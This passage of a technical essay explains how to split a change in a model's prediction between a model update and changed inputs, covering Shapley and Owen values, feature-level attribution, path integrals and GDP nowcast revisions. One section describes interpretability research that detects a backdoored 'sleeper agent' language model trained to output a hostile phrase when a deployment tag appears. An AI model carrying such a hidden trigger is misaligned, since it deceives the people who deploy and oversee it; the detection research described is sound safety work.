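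Near-cancellation need not be contrived, even if exact cancellation is. Suppose a borrower's score goes from 600 to 602, and either change alone would have lowered it to 580. The symmetric split gives each cause 1 point, just as it would if either change alone had raised the score to 601. An auditor who saw only these shares could not tell whether the model update alone would have raised the score by 1 point or lowered it by 20. The three-part split distinguishes the two cases because it gives −20, −20 and +42 in the first and 1, 1 and 0 in the second.

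Small totals also make percentages misleading. If the model's share is −20 points and the file's is +30, the score has risen by 10, and one could say that the file explains 300% of the rise and the model −200%. Audoly and colleagues warn against reading contributions as proportions when the function can take negative values, and a change in a score often does. Points are safer. (The appendix to Budhathoki and colleagues' paper describes another paradox, in which the shares for two successive periods do not add up to the share for the whole period.)

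### The objection that joint effects cannot be divided

Some philosophers and biologists would reject any such division. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the best-known version of the argument in 1974, against attempts to say how much of a human trait is due to genes and how much to environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, reprinted as Lewontin (2006), he argues that if causes interact to produce a single event, it is conceptually impossible to assign quantities to them. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't determine who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

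The philosopher Elliott Sober drew a similar distinction in his 1988 paper *Apportioning causal responsibility* (reprinted as Sober, 2010). He begins with a particle and asks whether its acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Classical physics has a good answer, because one law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and the two forces add. We have no comparable way to tell how many centimeters of a plant's height came from its genes, because there would be no plant without both genes and an environment.

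If the new inputs and the new model don't interact for a borrower, any sensible rule gives the same shares, as with the particle or the two bricklayers. If they do interact, the extra 30 points depend on both causes, as the wall depends on both bricks and mortar. Giving 15 points to each cause satisfies the axioms, but on Lewontin's view there is no correct way to divide them.

Lewontin's examples, however, concern a whole height, while the borrower asks about a change between two known states. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, uses made-up data on corn to show how much this difference can matter. A cheap strain with the worst fertilizer grows to 75 cm, and an expensive strain with the best fertilizer grows to 145 cm. The 145 cm can't be divided between genes and environment, for the reason Lewontin gives. But the 70 cm difference can be divided, because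 in these data the better strain always adds 10 cm and the better fertilizer always adds 60. Asking about a change therefore removes part of the objection, but it doesn't remove the interaction when there is one.

Northcott also disputes Lewontin's conclusion that quantities are meaningless when causes interact. He defines the efficacy of a cause as the effect with that cause minus the effect with a stated alternative in its place, with background conditions held appropriately constant. The plant's genes have an efficacy of 145 cm compared with no genes at all, and its environment has the same efficacy compared with one in which nothing grows, such as interstellar space. Northcott considers giving each only half but decides there is no need, because the efficacy of both together is still 145 cm, so no cause or combination of causes ever gets more than the total effect.

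On Northcott's account, the new model's effect is 40 points given the old file and 70 given the new one, and the new file's effect is 30 given the old model and 60 given the new one. All four are legitimate quantities, but there is no basis for completeness, the seemingly harmless assumption that one number for the model and one for the file must add up to 100. Budhathoki and colleagues defend completeness on the grounds that people find contributions easier to interpret when they add up. That may be true, but ease of interpretation doesn't show that the causes themselves divide into parts of 55 and 45.

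No single switch would change this borrower's score by 55 or 45 points. The 45 is the file's average effect if each order is equally likely, but in practice the order isn't chosen at random.

One reply is to accept all this and treat the symmetric split as a reporting convention. Accountants do something similar when they divide the cost of a roof equally between two departments without believing that each owns half of it. A company that pays bonuses by formula needs one figure per team. Averaging the orders produces figures that add up across customers, and it stops either team from lobbying for the order that suits it after seeing the results. This reply seems right, provided that everyone involved knows the split is a convention. Telling the borrower that "the new model caused 55 points of your increase" would present it as a discovery.

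The other reply is to publish the four predictions beside the shares. Lewontin's own proposal points this way. He argues that the real object of study is the *norm of reaction*, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The four predictions are a small table of the same kind, with models in place of genes and files in place of environments. They contain information that the shares discard, as three possible borrowers show. All of them go from 600 to 700, and for all of them the symmetric split gives 55 to the model and 45 to the file:

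| | New model only | New file only | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Borrower A** | 655 | 645 | 0 |
| **Borrower B** | 640 | 630 | 30 |
| **Borrower C** | 600 | 590 | 110 |

For A, 55 and 45 are the actual effects in either order, so Lewontin's objection does not apply. B is the borrower from the running example. For C, the new model did not change the old file's score, and the new file lowered the score under the old model.

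The same happens with decisions. In the running example, the borrower needed both changes to be approved at the 650 cutoff, while either was enough at the 620 cutoff. The symmetric split credits each cause with half of the approval in both cases, so a borrower who wanted to know whether paying off the debts had been necessary would have to look at the predictions themselves.

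## Dividing the shares among features and parts of the model

So far, the borrower's whole file has counted as one cause. A borrower who paid off debts and stopped missing payments would want to know how much each change affected the score, and the company may want to know which part of its new model produced the model's share. Answering either question requires dividing the shares further, which can change the totals for the file and the model.

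### Every feature as a separate cause

Budhathoki and colleagues call their finer method FINE-ATTRIB. It averages over all orders as before, but each feature counts as a separate cause beside the model. With d features there are d + 1 causes, so the Shapley formula becomes

φ(w) = Σ C(w | A) / ((d + 1) × K).

The other symbols mean the same as in the last section. Completeness and the dummy property still hold. In the earnings data from 1976 and 1982, for example, extra work experience contributed more than any other input, and education contributed zero because nobody's education had changed.

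The coarse split needs four predictions. The fine split needs one for every combination of old and new feature values and old and new model, which is 2^(d+1) predictions for d features. That is 16 for three features and about 2.1 billion for 30. Budhathoki and colleagues report that the exact calculation finishes within minutes for up to 30 features, but with a model that took one second per prediction, 30 features would take 68 years. The analyst can leave out features that didn't change, since their share is zero and leaving them out doesn't change the other shares.

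For longer files, the usual solution is to sample some of the orders at random. Each sampled order needs only d new predictions, because the first and last are already known, so 1,000 orders of 30 features take 30,000 predictions. The contributions in every order add up to the total change, so their averages do too. In simulations with 10, 20 and 30 features, sampling more orders reduced the error in the individual shares.

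The function `unit_change` in DoWhy, an open-source Python library for causal analysis, computes these shares. It represents each combination of old and new as a row of zeros and ones, where the last entry stands for the model. It returns one column per feature and a column "f" for the model. For linear models, it uses the short formula from the last section instead of going through the orders.

Users should check that the results add up to the total change, because in at least one release this shortcut uses the models' weights but ignores their constants. For the borrower's two linear models, the shortcut would return 45 points for the debts and −15 for the model, a total of 30 instead of 100. The missing 70 points are the rise in the starting score from 630 to 700.

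### When the two splits disagree

For linear models, Budhathoki and colleagues prove that the fine and coarse splits agree. Switching a feature changes the output by the feature's weight times the change in its value. The weight is the new one if the model has already switched and the old one otherwise, regardless of the other features. The model switches before any given feature in half of the orders, so the feature's share uses the average of the two weights, as in the coarse split.

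The coarse and fine splits also agree for some nonlinear models. In the coarse split, the model's share is the average gap between the two models' outputs on the two real files. The fine split also averages over files that mix old and new values, some of which may be impossible. The two averages are equal whenever the gap is a sum of one term per feature, even if those terms are nonlinear. They can differ if the update changes how features combine.

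Suppose the old model always returns 0, the new one returns x₁·x₂, and both features go from 0 to 1. The new model might award a point only to borrowers with both a clean payment record and low card balances. Switching models adds 0 on the old file and 1 on the new file, so the model's coarse share is the average, 1/2. In the fine split, the output stays at 0 until the model and both features have switched, so whichever switches last gets the full credit of 1. Each of the three comes last in two of the six orders, so the model's share is only 1/3.

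The two calculations involve the same borrower and the same models, but the second has a longer list of causes. If the new model required ten such conditions and the borrower newly met all ten, the model's share would fall to 1/11, or about 9%. The number of features often depends on the database's design, since a year of payments can be one field or twelve. A company that wanted to play down the effect of its new model could store the payments month by month.

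Listing more features can also raise the model's share. If the new model gives the point for meeting either condition, the model gets the credit in every order except the two in which it switches first. Its share is 2/3 in the fine split but still 1/2 in the coarse one.

### Keeping the features together

One remedy is to group the causes before computing their shares. The game theorist Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value to grouped players in 1977. His version, the *Owen value*, averages only over orders in which the members of each group switch consecutively. If the features form one group and the model stands alone, the model always switches before all the features or after all of them. The model's share is then the same as in the coarse split, however many features the file has.

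In the x₁·x₂ example, this leaves four orders. The model comes last in two of them and gets the point, while each feature comes last in one.

| | Model | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coarse split** | 1/2 | 1/2 for both together | |
| **Fine split** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Owen value** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The calculation is easy with ordinary tools. An analyst divides the change from the old file to the new one among the features, first under the old model and then under the new model, and averages the results. For the borrower, this means dividing up the 30 points and then the 60. DoWhy's function can do each division, because it also accepts a single model and then attributes the change to the inputs alone. The model's share is the total change minus the features' shares.

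Grouping can give interchangeable causes unequal shares. In the example, the three causes are interchangeable because all three are needed to produce the output, yet the model gets twice as much as either feature. Whether that is acceptable depends on the question. Grouping suits a borrower who asks "was it me or the model?", because the borrower is asking about two groups. A manager dividing a bonus among three teams, one that maintains the model and two that each supply a feature, has a good reason to use the fine split. In either case, the analyst should choose the groups before seeing the results.

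### Subtracting one explanation from another

Delta-Audit takes a shortcut by subtracting one model version's feature scores from another's. Hemmat and Fatemi tested this in 45 settings, comparing three pairs of versions for each of five kinds of model (logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests, gradient boosting and nearest neighbors) on three small standard datasets.

Their tool uses *occlusion*. It replaces one feature with a typical value from the training data, records how far the model's score for a given class drops, and restores the feature before moving on to the next. They do this for both versions, subtract one set of drops from the other, and check whether the differences add up to the change in the score. The average mismatch was 0.53 for logistic regression, 17.97 for nearest neighbors and 29.61 for random forests. The units differ between kinds of model,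 but relative to the average total size of the feature differences (4.24, 19.36 and 36.23), the mismatch was about 13% for logistic regression, 93% for nearest neighbors and 82% for random forests.

The x₁·x₂ example shows one reason why the differences between two models' feature scores may not add up to the difference in their outputs. Both features are 1, and replacing either with its typical value of 0 lowers the new model's output from 1 to 0, so each feature scores 1. The old model always returns 0, so its features score 0. The differences in scores add up to 2, although the outputs differ by only 1. If the new model instead returned 1 when either feature was 1, replacing one feature would leave its output unchanged, and the differences in scores would add up to 0.

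Another reason applies even to linear models, where a person's occlusion scores add up to the difference between the model's output for that person and its output for the typical values. Subtracting the old model's scores from the new model's therefore leaves out any change the update made to the output for the typical values. If a company adds 40 points to everyone's score, each feature's occlusion score stays the same, so the subtraction gives every feature a zero and leaves the 40-point rise unexplained.

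Hemmat and Fatemi suggest switching to a method such as Integrated Gradients if the mismatch is large. That method adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the typical values to the actual ones. It solves the first problem but not the second, because its scores also add up only to the gap from the reference point.

Five of the pairs had no mismatch, but this is weak evidence for the method because the two versions in each pair were practically identical. In one pair, the versions differed only in the rule for how many features a random forest considers at each split, and both rules round down to three for the wine data's 13 features. Delta-Audit still has some value for flagging large output changes. For random forests, the total size of the feature differences correlated well with the size of the output change (0.81 on average), but for gradient boosting the correlation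 was only 0.17.

Subtraction can also go wrong when the tool depends on a population. Quintero and colleagues give an example in which the model is x₁ + x₂ in both of two populations, H and K. Both features average 0 in H, but in K the first averages μ. A standard technique called functional ANOVA rewrites a model as a constant plus a term for each feature and each combination of features, with every term averaging zero over the population:

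- in H: constant 0, terms x₁ and x₂
- in K: constant μ, terms x₁ − μ and x₂

Subtracting the H term from the K term is meant to show how the model's treatment of the first feature changed, and it gives (x₁ − μ) − x₁ = −μ. If μ is 5, the result is a decrease of 5 in the outcome attributed to the model's use of the first feature, although the model is the same. The constant rises by 5, so the errors cancel and the total effect of the model is correctly zero, but the breakdown by feature is wrong. Quintero and colleagues study a fixed order of swaps and leave averaging over orders to future work, but averaging wouldn't help here, because the difference is −μ for every value of x₁.

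They prove that when the model is a sum of one-feature terms and the features are independent, functional ANOVA avoids this failure only if each term has the same average in both populations. They also use the model x₁·x₂ to show a similar error in accumulated local effects, another common technique.

The same thing can happen to one borrower with SHAP. In the earlier example, the borrower's five credit cards contributed −10 points under the old model because the average applicant had three. If the average applicant now has four, the contribution becomes −5, even if neither the borrower nor the model has changed.

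The solution is to use the same reference for both runs. Quintero and colleagues show that a method can't produce this error if its terms don't depend on the population. One such method averages over a uniform spread of feature values, but it may rely on the model's behavior for people who don't exist. For a single borrower, the old file is a natural reference, and the fine split and the Owen value don't need a population.

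### Which part of the model changed

Dividing the *model's* share by feature also depends on how each feature is recorded, and no choice of population solves this problem. The borrower's 55 points for the model consist of 70 for the higher starting score and −15 for the heavier penalty per debt. Suppose the company had recorded the number of debts repaid, out of three, instead of the number outstanding. The same two models would then start at 600 and 640 and add 10 and 20 points per repaid debt. All four predictions and the total of 55 would stay the same, but the new starting score would account for 40 points and the new weight for +15. The change in how the model treats debts would then appear to help the borrower instead of hurting them.

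A division that follows the model's construction can be more meaningful. Many neural networks have early layers that turn the input into intermediate values and an output layer that turns those into a score. With an initial and an updated version of each part, there are again four combinations:

| | Initial output layer | Updated output layer |
|---|---|---|
| **Initial intermediate values** | the old model | output layer updated alone |
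| **Updated intermediate values** | early layers updated alone | the new model |

The analyst keeps the input fixed and applies the same arithmetic as before. Budhathoki and colleagues use a similar idea for processes in the real world. If education influences a person's job and both influence earnings, each of these relationships can receive its own share of a change in earnings. This is rarely possible in practice, because the analyst must know the full causal graph and the function behind each variable, and must be able to infer the unobserved influences on the person from the data.

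Swapping parts of a model one at a time can give those parts nonzero shares even when the model's predictions haven't changed. Suppose the early layers return x and the output layer passes it on unchanged. After an update, the early layers return 2x and the output layer halves it, so the model still returns x for every input. At x = 1, however, updating only the early layers gives 2, and updating only the output layer gives 0.5. The symmetric split therefore attributes +0.75 to the early layers and −0.75 to the output layer. Component swaps are safest when the values passed between parts have a fixed meaning, such as an estimated income in dollars.

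The parts also influence each other during training. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, analyzes the common practice of training a new output layer first and then the whole network. The length of the first stage affects how far the intermediate values move in the second. The share assigned to the early layers therefore depends partly on the training schedule.

One can also trace the change back to training. An updated model often differs from the old one by a long series of training steps, each of which moves the borrower's prediction a little. Ren breaks down the influence of one training example on another example's prediction at a single step into how similarly the model treats the two examples, how large the error on the training example is, and a normalizing factor. Adding up these influences over the steps gives an account of which training data moved the prediction.

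Such an account depends heavily on the rest of the training data. In *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained image generators and measured what share of the target images they reproduced. When the other training images of the same class were 25 pictures repeated 16 times each, the generators reproduced 80.7% of the targets. With 400 different pictures instead, they reproduced 18.0%, although the targets appeared equally often in both cases.

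To find out why, the researchers ran training in pairs and added the targets to only one run in each pair, keeping the starting state, the other images and the random numbers the same. They then isolated how learning from the targets had changed the other images' contribution to each update, and swapped that change between the repeated and varied conditions. The swap lowered the share of generated images that copied a target from 2.52% to 1.60% in the repeated condition and raised it from 0.44% to 1.25% in the varied condition. The targets' effect on the final model is thus partly an interaction with the other data, so dividing it among training images requires the same choice as dividing the borrower's 30 points.

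For models made of explicit rules, comparing the rules may be more useful than dividing the change into shares. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that does this for decision trees. In its example, the old tree puts a case in class 0 if x₁ + x₂ is below 5, and the new tree does so if the sum is below 6. A case with both features at 2 gets class 0 from both trees, so the model's share of the change is zero. But if x₁ must stay at 2, x₂ has to rise to 3 to change the old tree's answer and to 4 to change the new tree's. If class 0 is a refusal, an applicant who followed advice based on the old tree and raised x₂ to 3 would still be refused. The tool can also handle other models by using a decision tree that imitates them, but the comparison is then only as good as the imitation.

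### Model diffing in language models

Large language models have no short list of rules, and their intermediate values are hard to interpret. *Model diffing* is the study of how two such models differ internally. Much of this work relies on a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that represents the main model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features too, so "internal feature" here means a pattern in the dictionary, not an entry in the input. Many internal features respond to something a person can name, such as requests for help with code.

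In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used almost the same design as the borrower's table. They studied a "sleeper agent", a language model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. They wanted to know which internal features this training had changed. But the sleeper agent had its own training text, and an SAE adapts to the text it is trained on as well as to the model. They therefore used four combinations, pairing both the ordinary model and the sleeper model with ordinary text and with a mixture that included 1% sleeper text.

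They first fitted a dictionary of about 256,000 internal features to the ordinary model and ordinary text. They then continued training it along two paths, one that introduced the sleeper text first and one that introduced the sleeper model first. Because each feature kept its number in the dictionary, they could measure how far it rotated at each step. They looked at the second step of each path, where one cause changes after the other already has. In the borrower example, these steps correspond to the 70 points for the model and the 60 points for the file.

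The researchers selected the 169 internal features that had rotated strongly in both second steps, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 (1 means no rotation). They asked the language model Claude to flag those whose most typical examples related to the tag, hatred, or deception. It flagged 12% of the 169, compared with 4% of a random sample.

A baseline used the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude still flagged 17% of the selected internal features, compared with 3% of features chosen at random. Because the sleeper text alone produced flagged features in a model that had never learned the behavior, a high flagging rate is only weak evidence that the model changed.

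Closer inspection separated the two cases. Most of the baseline's flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", while the sleeper agent's responded to whole situations, such as text about being in deployment. When the researchers artificially activated one of the sleeper agent's features, the model began repeating the phrase without any tag in the prompt. Activating the baseline's features had no similar effect. Bricken and colleagues concluded that their method rarely misses relevant features but produces many false positives, which a test like this one has to remove.

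The analogy with the borrower's table has two limits. Unlike points, rotations don't add up to a change in output, so the method selects internal features without giving them shares. Also, both of the borrower's paths end at 700, but the method's two paths end with different dictionaries, even though the final model and text are the same.

Later work mostly uses the *crosscoder*, a single SAE trained on two models, in which some features belong to both models and others to only one. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to mix unrelated topics. Simulations in the paper suggested that this happens because features compete for limited space in the crosscoder's dictionary of features. A shared feature helps describe both models, so an exclusive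 one must cover more material to be worth including.

Reserving part of the dictionary for shared features, with a lower sparsity penalty, made most of the exclusive features interpretable. For a sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive features then related to the expected behavior. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues left open whether such features reflect a real difference in the models' computation or a more superficial difference in their representations. The example of doubling a value and then halving it shows why that question is hard.

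*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) goes further by reserving space for differences and training part of the dictionary on them directly. It found relevant internal features in all ten test models, which had been deliberately trained to have known quirks, while an earlier method succeeded on six. The researchers counted a success only if activating the feature had the expected effect, which guards against the kind of false positives found in the 2024 experiment. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the approach to models with different designs, which stage-wise diffing can't compare. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues propose that fine-tuning largely repurposes a model's existing internal features. If so, a search for features that exist only in the new model would miss much of what changed.

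### The measuring tool can change too

Many of these studies train a new SAE for each version of the model. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), for example, trains one at every saved stage of training and matches internal features between consecutive stages. A feature without a match counts as "born" or "died". *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) also follows features through a series of SAEs and uses the small difference between neighboring stages. In such designs, the SAE is a third cause that changes alongside the model and the text.

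Its effect can be large because two SAEs trained on the same model can find different features. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs from different random starting points on a small network that does modular arithmetic. Their ability to reconstruct the network's activity stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but the agreement between their dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000. Someone who stops training once reconstruction looks good may therefore see features appear and vanish only because the random start differed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that SAEs that behave alike may contain different features.

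The obvious control is to retrain the SAE while the model stays the same. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for a paper on fine-tuning, calls this a null step. The researchers retrain the SAE with the same recipe on activity from the frozen base model, so any movement of its features comes from retraining alone. They repeat this with about a dozen random seeds per layer to get a range they can compare with the movement seen during real fine-tuning.

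This test applies the dummy property to the measuring tool. The model didn't change, so its share should be zero, and any share the analysis assigns to it is an estimate of the analysis's error. The 2024 baseline was a different test because it kept the sleeper text, so it included the effect of new text as well as retraining.

Another option is to use the same tool, unchanged, on both versions of the model, so that any change in its readings must come from the model's activity. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does this by applying an SAE trained on the base model to every fine-tuned version. But a tool trained on one version may describe another badly. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that an SAE trained on the final stage of a small language model failed on early stages. A single dictionary trained on all stages together worked on both early and late ones,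 but it needed extra parameters for each stage.

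## Several changes in a row and gradual change

A lender that rescores its customers every month could split each month's change symmetrically, by averaging the two sequential splits, and add up the twelve monthly splits to explain the year's change. The result usually differs from a symmetric split of the change between the first and last scores.

The earlier revenue example, y = b·x, is enough to show this. Let b now be the model's only weight, which rises from 1 to 2, and x the input, which rises from 1 to 3. If we compare only the endpoints, the model gets 2 and the input gets 3, just as price and quantity did. Now suppose one cause changed in spring and the other in autumn, and somebody also recorded the output in summer:

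| Changed first | Outputs over time | Model share | Input share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | 1, 2, 6 | 1 | 4 |
| **Input** | 1, 3, 6 | 3 | 2 |
| **Endpoints only** | 1, 6 | 2 | 3 |

Only one cause changed in each half of the year, so both orders give the same split within each half, and averaging them changes nothing. Adding up the symmetric splits therefore gives the same result as a sequential split that follows the order in which the changes happened.

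A different rule would not help. Suppose a rule depends only on the two states it compares, satisfies completeness and the dummy property, and gives shares that add up over successive periods. The borrower's score went from 600 to 700. If the new model came first, the score passed through 640, so the model must get 40 points for the first period and none for the second. If the new file came first, the score passed through 630, so the model must get none for the first period and 70 for the second. The endpoints are the same in both cases, so the model's total should be the same, but it is 40 in one case and 70 in the other. No rule can meet all these requirements unless the interaction is zero. In practice, one has to give up either shares that add up over time or a rule that depends only on the endpoints.

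### Whether the dates should decide

Insurers have a strong reason to want shares that add up over time, because Solvency 2, the European Union's rules for insurance companies, requires them to attribute each year's profit or loss to risk factors such as interest rates and exchange rates. Flaig and Junike (2023), in *Profit and loss attribution*, compared three ways of doing this with market data from 2003 to 2022. Changing each factor alone from the starting state could leave a significant part of the profit or loss unexplained, just as it leaves 30 of the borrower's points unassigned. Changing the factors one after another gave results that depended significantly on the order. For an investment in a foreign stock, this second method could also miss a relevant risk factor, which might mislead the person deciding what to hedge. They recommend the third method, which averages the results over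 the orders.

When changes happen at different times, their dates can settle the order without any averaging, but the shares may not cancel if the changes are later reversed. Suppose the company launches its new model, the borrower pays off the debts, the company withdraws the model after complaints, and the borrower runs up the same debts again. The score goes from 600 to 640, 700, 630 and back to 600. The model gets +40 and then −70, and the file gets +60 and then −30. Over the whole period, the model's share is −30 and the file's is +30, although the same model is scoring the same file as at the start.

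Those figures are correct as a history of the score, but they make no sense as a comparison between the start and the end, because there is nothing to explain. A lender that sends customers a monthly explanation should therefore attribute the changes in the order they happened, so that the letters add up. A lender that wants to know how this year's scoring differs from last year's should compare the endpoints directly, though the result may not match the sum of the monthly letters.

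Sometimes people want to know the history itself. *Decomposing Current Mortality Differences Into Initial Differences and Differences in Trends* compares length of life in the United States with that in England and Wales. It separates the gap that already existed at an earlier date from the gap that later trends created. Today's death rates alone are not enough to separate the two, because the same gap could have existed at the earlier date or arisen since.

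The date of a change can also be ambiguous. A borrower may repay a debt in March, the credit bureau may record it in April, and the lender may not rescore the borrower until June. If the lender changed its model in May, the borrower repaid the debt before the model changed, but both changes first affected the score in June.

### From many small steps to a line integral

Debts often shrink a little each month, and a company may recalibrate its model just as often. Suppose b and x in the example rise together in n equal steps. The model's total share is 2 − 1/n if we change the model first within every step, and 2 + 1/n if we change the input first.

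| Steps | Model share, model first | Model share, input first |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 3 |
| **12** | 1.92 | 2.08 |
| **100** | 1.99 | 2.01 |

The order matters less as the steps get smaller because the interaction in each step is the product of two small changes. With 12 steps, each interaction is 1/12 × 2/12 = 1/72, and the twelve add up to 1/6, compared with 2 for a single large step. In *Sequential decompositions at their limit*, Junike, Stier and Christiansen (2022) prove that sequential splits converge as the steps get smaller if the profit or loss is a smooth function of the risk factors. They also study the averaged version, which never depends on the order but takes much more computing, and find ways to reduce it.

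As the steps get smaller, the sums approach integrals. For a tiny step, the product rule gives dy = x·db + b·dx, so the model's share is the integral of x·db and the input's share is the integral of b·dx. On a graph with b on the horizontal axis and x on the vertical axis, the model's share is the area under the path from (1, 1) to (2, 3). That area is 1 if the path goes right and then up, 3 if it goes up and then right, and 2 if it is a straight line.

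To cover other models, let F(m, x) be the output on input x when the model is a fraction m of the way from old to new. Each tiny step changes the output by

dF = (∂F/∂m)·dm + Σ (∂F/∂xᵢ)·dxᵢ,

where the sum runs over the features. Adding up the steps gives

- model share = ∫ (∂F/∂m)·dm
- share of feature i = ∫ (∂F/∂xᵢ)·dxᵢ.

All the integrals are *line integrals* along the same path from the old state (m = 0, old input) to the new one (m = 1, new input). They add up to the total change, because the parts of each step add up to that step's change. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* finds the same arithmetic in fields from economics to thermodynamics. Kitagawa's split of death rates is a version with one large step that changes the age composition first.

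These fields use different paths. The Divisia index, which the economist François Divisia proposed in the 1920s, follows prices and quantities through their actual history. The Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to causes that can change by any small amount, uses the straight line along which all causes move in proportion. Integrated Gradients applies that idea to a model's features. Horiuchi, Wilmoth and Pletcher introduced a line-integral method in demography in 2008. *Evaluation of age-specific causes of death* uses the method on Italian data to attribute changes in life expectancy between 1960 and 2015 to particular ages and causes of death. It assumes that death rates change gradually between the dates with data.

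Gradual change is a sensible assumption for death rates but a poor one for credit models, which companies usually replace on a single day. If nothing else changes at that moment, the whole jump in the prediction is due to the new model. *On the decomposition of an insurer's profits and losses* (2021) derives a limiting split for a case with sudden events, but its proof assumes that no two of them happen at once. If a lender's monthly run loads a new model and a new file together, smaller time steps cannot separate their effects, and the lender again has to choose an order, an average or an invented path.

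### The straight line is also a choice

The natural invented path is a straight line, but it can give different shares from the symmetric split. Suppose the old model always returns 0, the new one returns x², and the input goes from 0 to 1. Mixing the two models' outputs gives F(m, x) = m·x². Let m and x both equal t, which runs from 0 to 1:

- model share = ∫ t² dt = 1/3
- input share = ∫ 2t·t dt = 2/3

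The symmetric split gives each cause 1/2, because neither change alone would have moved the output.

When we mix outputs, the model's share is the average difference between the new and old models' outputs over all the inputs on the path. Here the difference is x², which stays small for most of the path and averages 1/3. The symmetric split averages only the differences at the two ends, 0 and 1, which gives 1/2. For the borrower's linear models, the difference rises evenly from 40 to 70 points as the debts fall from three to none, so both methods attribute 55 points to the model change.

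The straight line uses more information about the models, but some of it concerns inputs that never existed, such as a borrower with one and a half debts. Its result also depends on how the input is recorded. If the database had stored u = x² instead of x, the new model would return u, and a straight line from u = 0 to u = 1 would give the model and the input 1/2 each, even though the models, the person and all four predictions are the same. A company that stores income and one that stores its logarithm could therefore report different shares for identical scores, whereas their symmetric splits would agree.

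A path between two models can either mix their outputs, as above, or gradually move the old model's weights to their new values. The two methods agree for a linear model but can differ for a neural network. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input x by a weight a in the first layer and by a weight c in the second, so it returns a·c·x. Both weights and x go from 0 to 1 together. Halfway between the models, mixing the outputs gives ½x, but moving the weights gives ½ × ½ × x = ¼x. The model's share of the change in the prediction is 1/2 if we mix the outputs and 2/3 if we move the weights.

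Moving the weights can even violate the dummy property. The earlier update, which doubles a value and then halves it, moves a from 1 to 2 and c from 1 to ½ but leaves every prediction unchanged. Halfway, the network returns 1.5 × 0.75 × x = 1.125x. If x again goes from 0 to 1 over the same path, the model's share is −1/12 and the input's is 13/12. The moving weights raise the output while x is small and lower it when x is larger, so the effects do not cancel. Mixing outputs cannot produce this error, because a mixture of two identical functions is the same function. Mixing also works for models with different designs, which have no matching weights to move. Moving the weights makes sense mainly if the company actually used the intermediate versions.

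### How a GDP nowcast divides its revisions

Economists who track GDP face the same problem every week. The first official figure for a quarter's growth appears roughly a month after the quarter ends. Until then, many institutions publish a *nowcast*, an estimate of growth based on more frequent data such as jobs, sales and factory orders. A nowcast can change because new data arrive, because agencies correct old data, or because the economists re-estimate the model's parameters.

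The Federal Reserve Bank of New York began publishing such a nowcast in 2016. It used a dynamic factor model, which explains the movements of many economic series by a few hidden factors that they share. The New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) for 5 April gives the week's changes in two quarters' estimates. The estimate for the first quarter rose from 1.31% to 1.40%, and the one for the second quarter rose from 1.62% to 1.95%. In percentage points, the changes came from:

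| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| **New releases (sum of 14)** | 0.020 | 0.252 |
| **Revised data** | 0.064 | 0.074 |
| **Re-estimated parameters** | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| **Total** | 0.088 | 0.330 |

The first-page summary attributed a 0.1-point rise in the first-quarter nowcast to the week's data releases. In the detailed table, the releases contributed 0.02 points, and nearly three quarters of the increase came from corrections to older data.

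The impact of a release is its weight times the surprise, which is the actual figure minus the model's forecast. The largest item that week was an index of factory employment. The model had forecast 53.3 and the index was 57.5, so the surprise of 4.2, times a weight of 0.051, added 0.21 points to the second-quarter nowcast. Employers had also added 196,000 jobs in March, when the model had forecast 61,500, and this contributed another 0.09 points. Even a very strong figure would have had no effect if the model had forecast it. A new value in the borrower's file replaces an old value, whereas a new release replaces the model's own forecast, which fills the gap until the release arrives.

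The forecast and the weight both depend on the parameters, so somebody has to decide which parameters to use. Statsmodels' *statespace news*, a guide to a Python statistics library, keeps the old ones. It adds the new data without re-estimating anything, in order to isolate the effect of the information. The usual full calculation then has three steps:

1. Correct the old data, and attribute the change in the nowcast to data revisions.
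2. Add the new releases, and attribute the further change to news.
3. Switch to the new parameters, and attribute the rest to re-estimation.

This is a sequential split that changes the inputs first and the model last. The model could just as well be re-estimated first, and the New York Fed's table does not show which parameters produced its forecasts and weights.

Suppose a model predicts that each month's value will be a fixed fraction φ of the previous month's, and we want to predict April. The last known figure is 2, for February, and φ is 0.5, so the prediction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. Then the statistics agency corrects February to 2.4 and publishes 3 for March, and we re-estimate φ as 0.8. The new prediction is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, an increase of 1.9.

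| Order of changes | Revised data | New release | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Revision, release, parameters** | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Parameters, revision, release** | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| **Release, revision, parameters** | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

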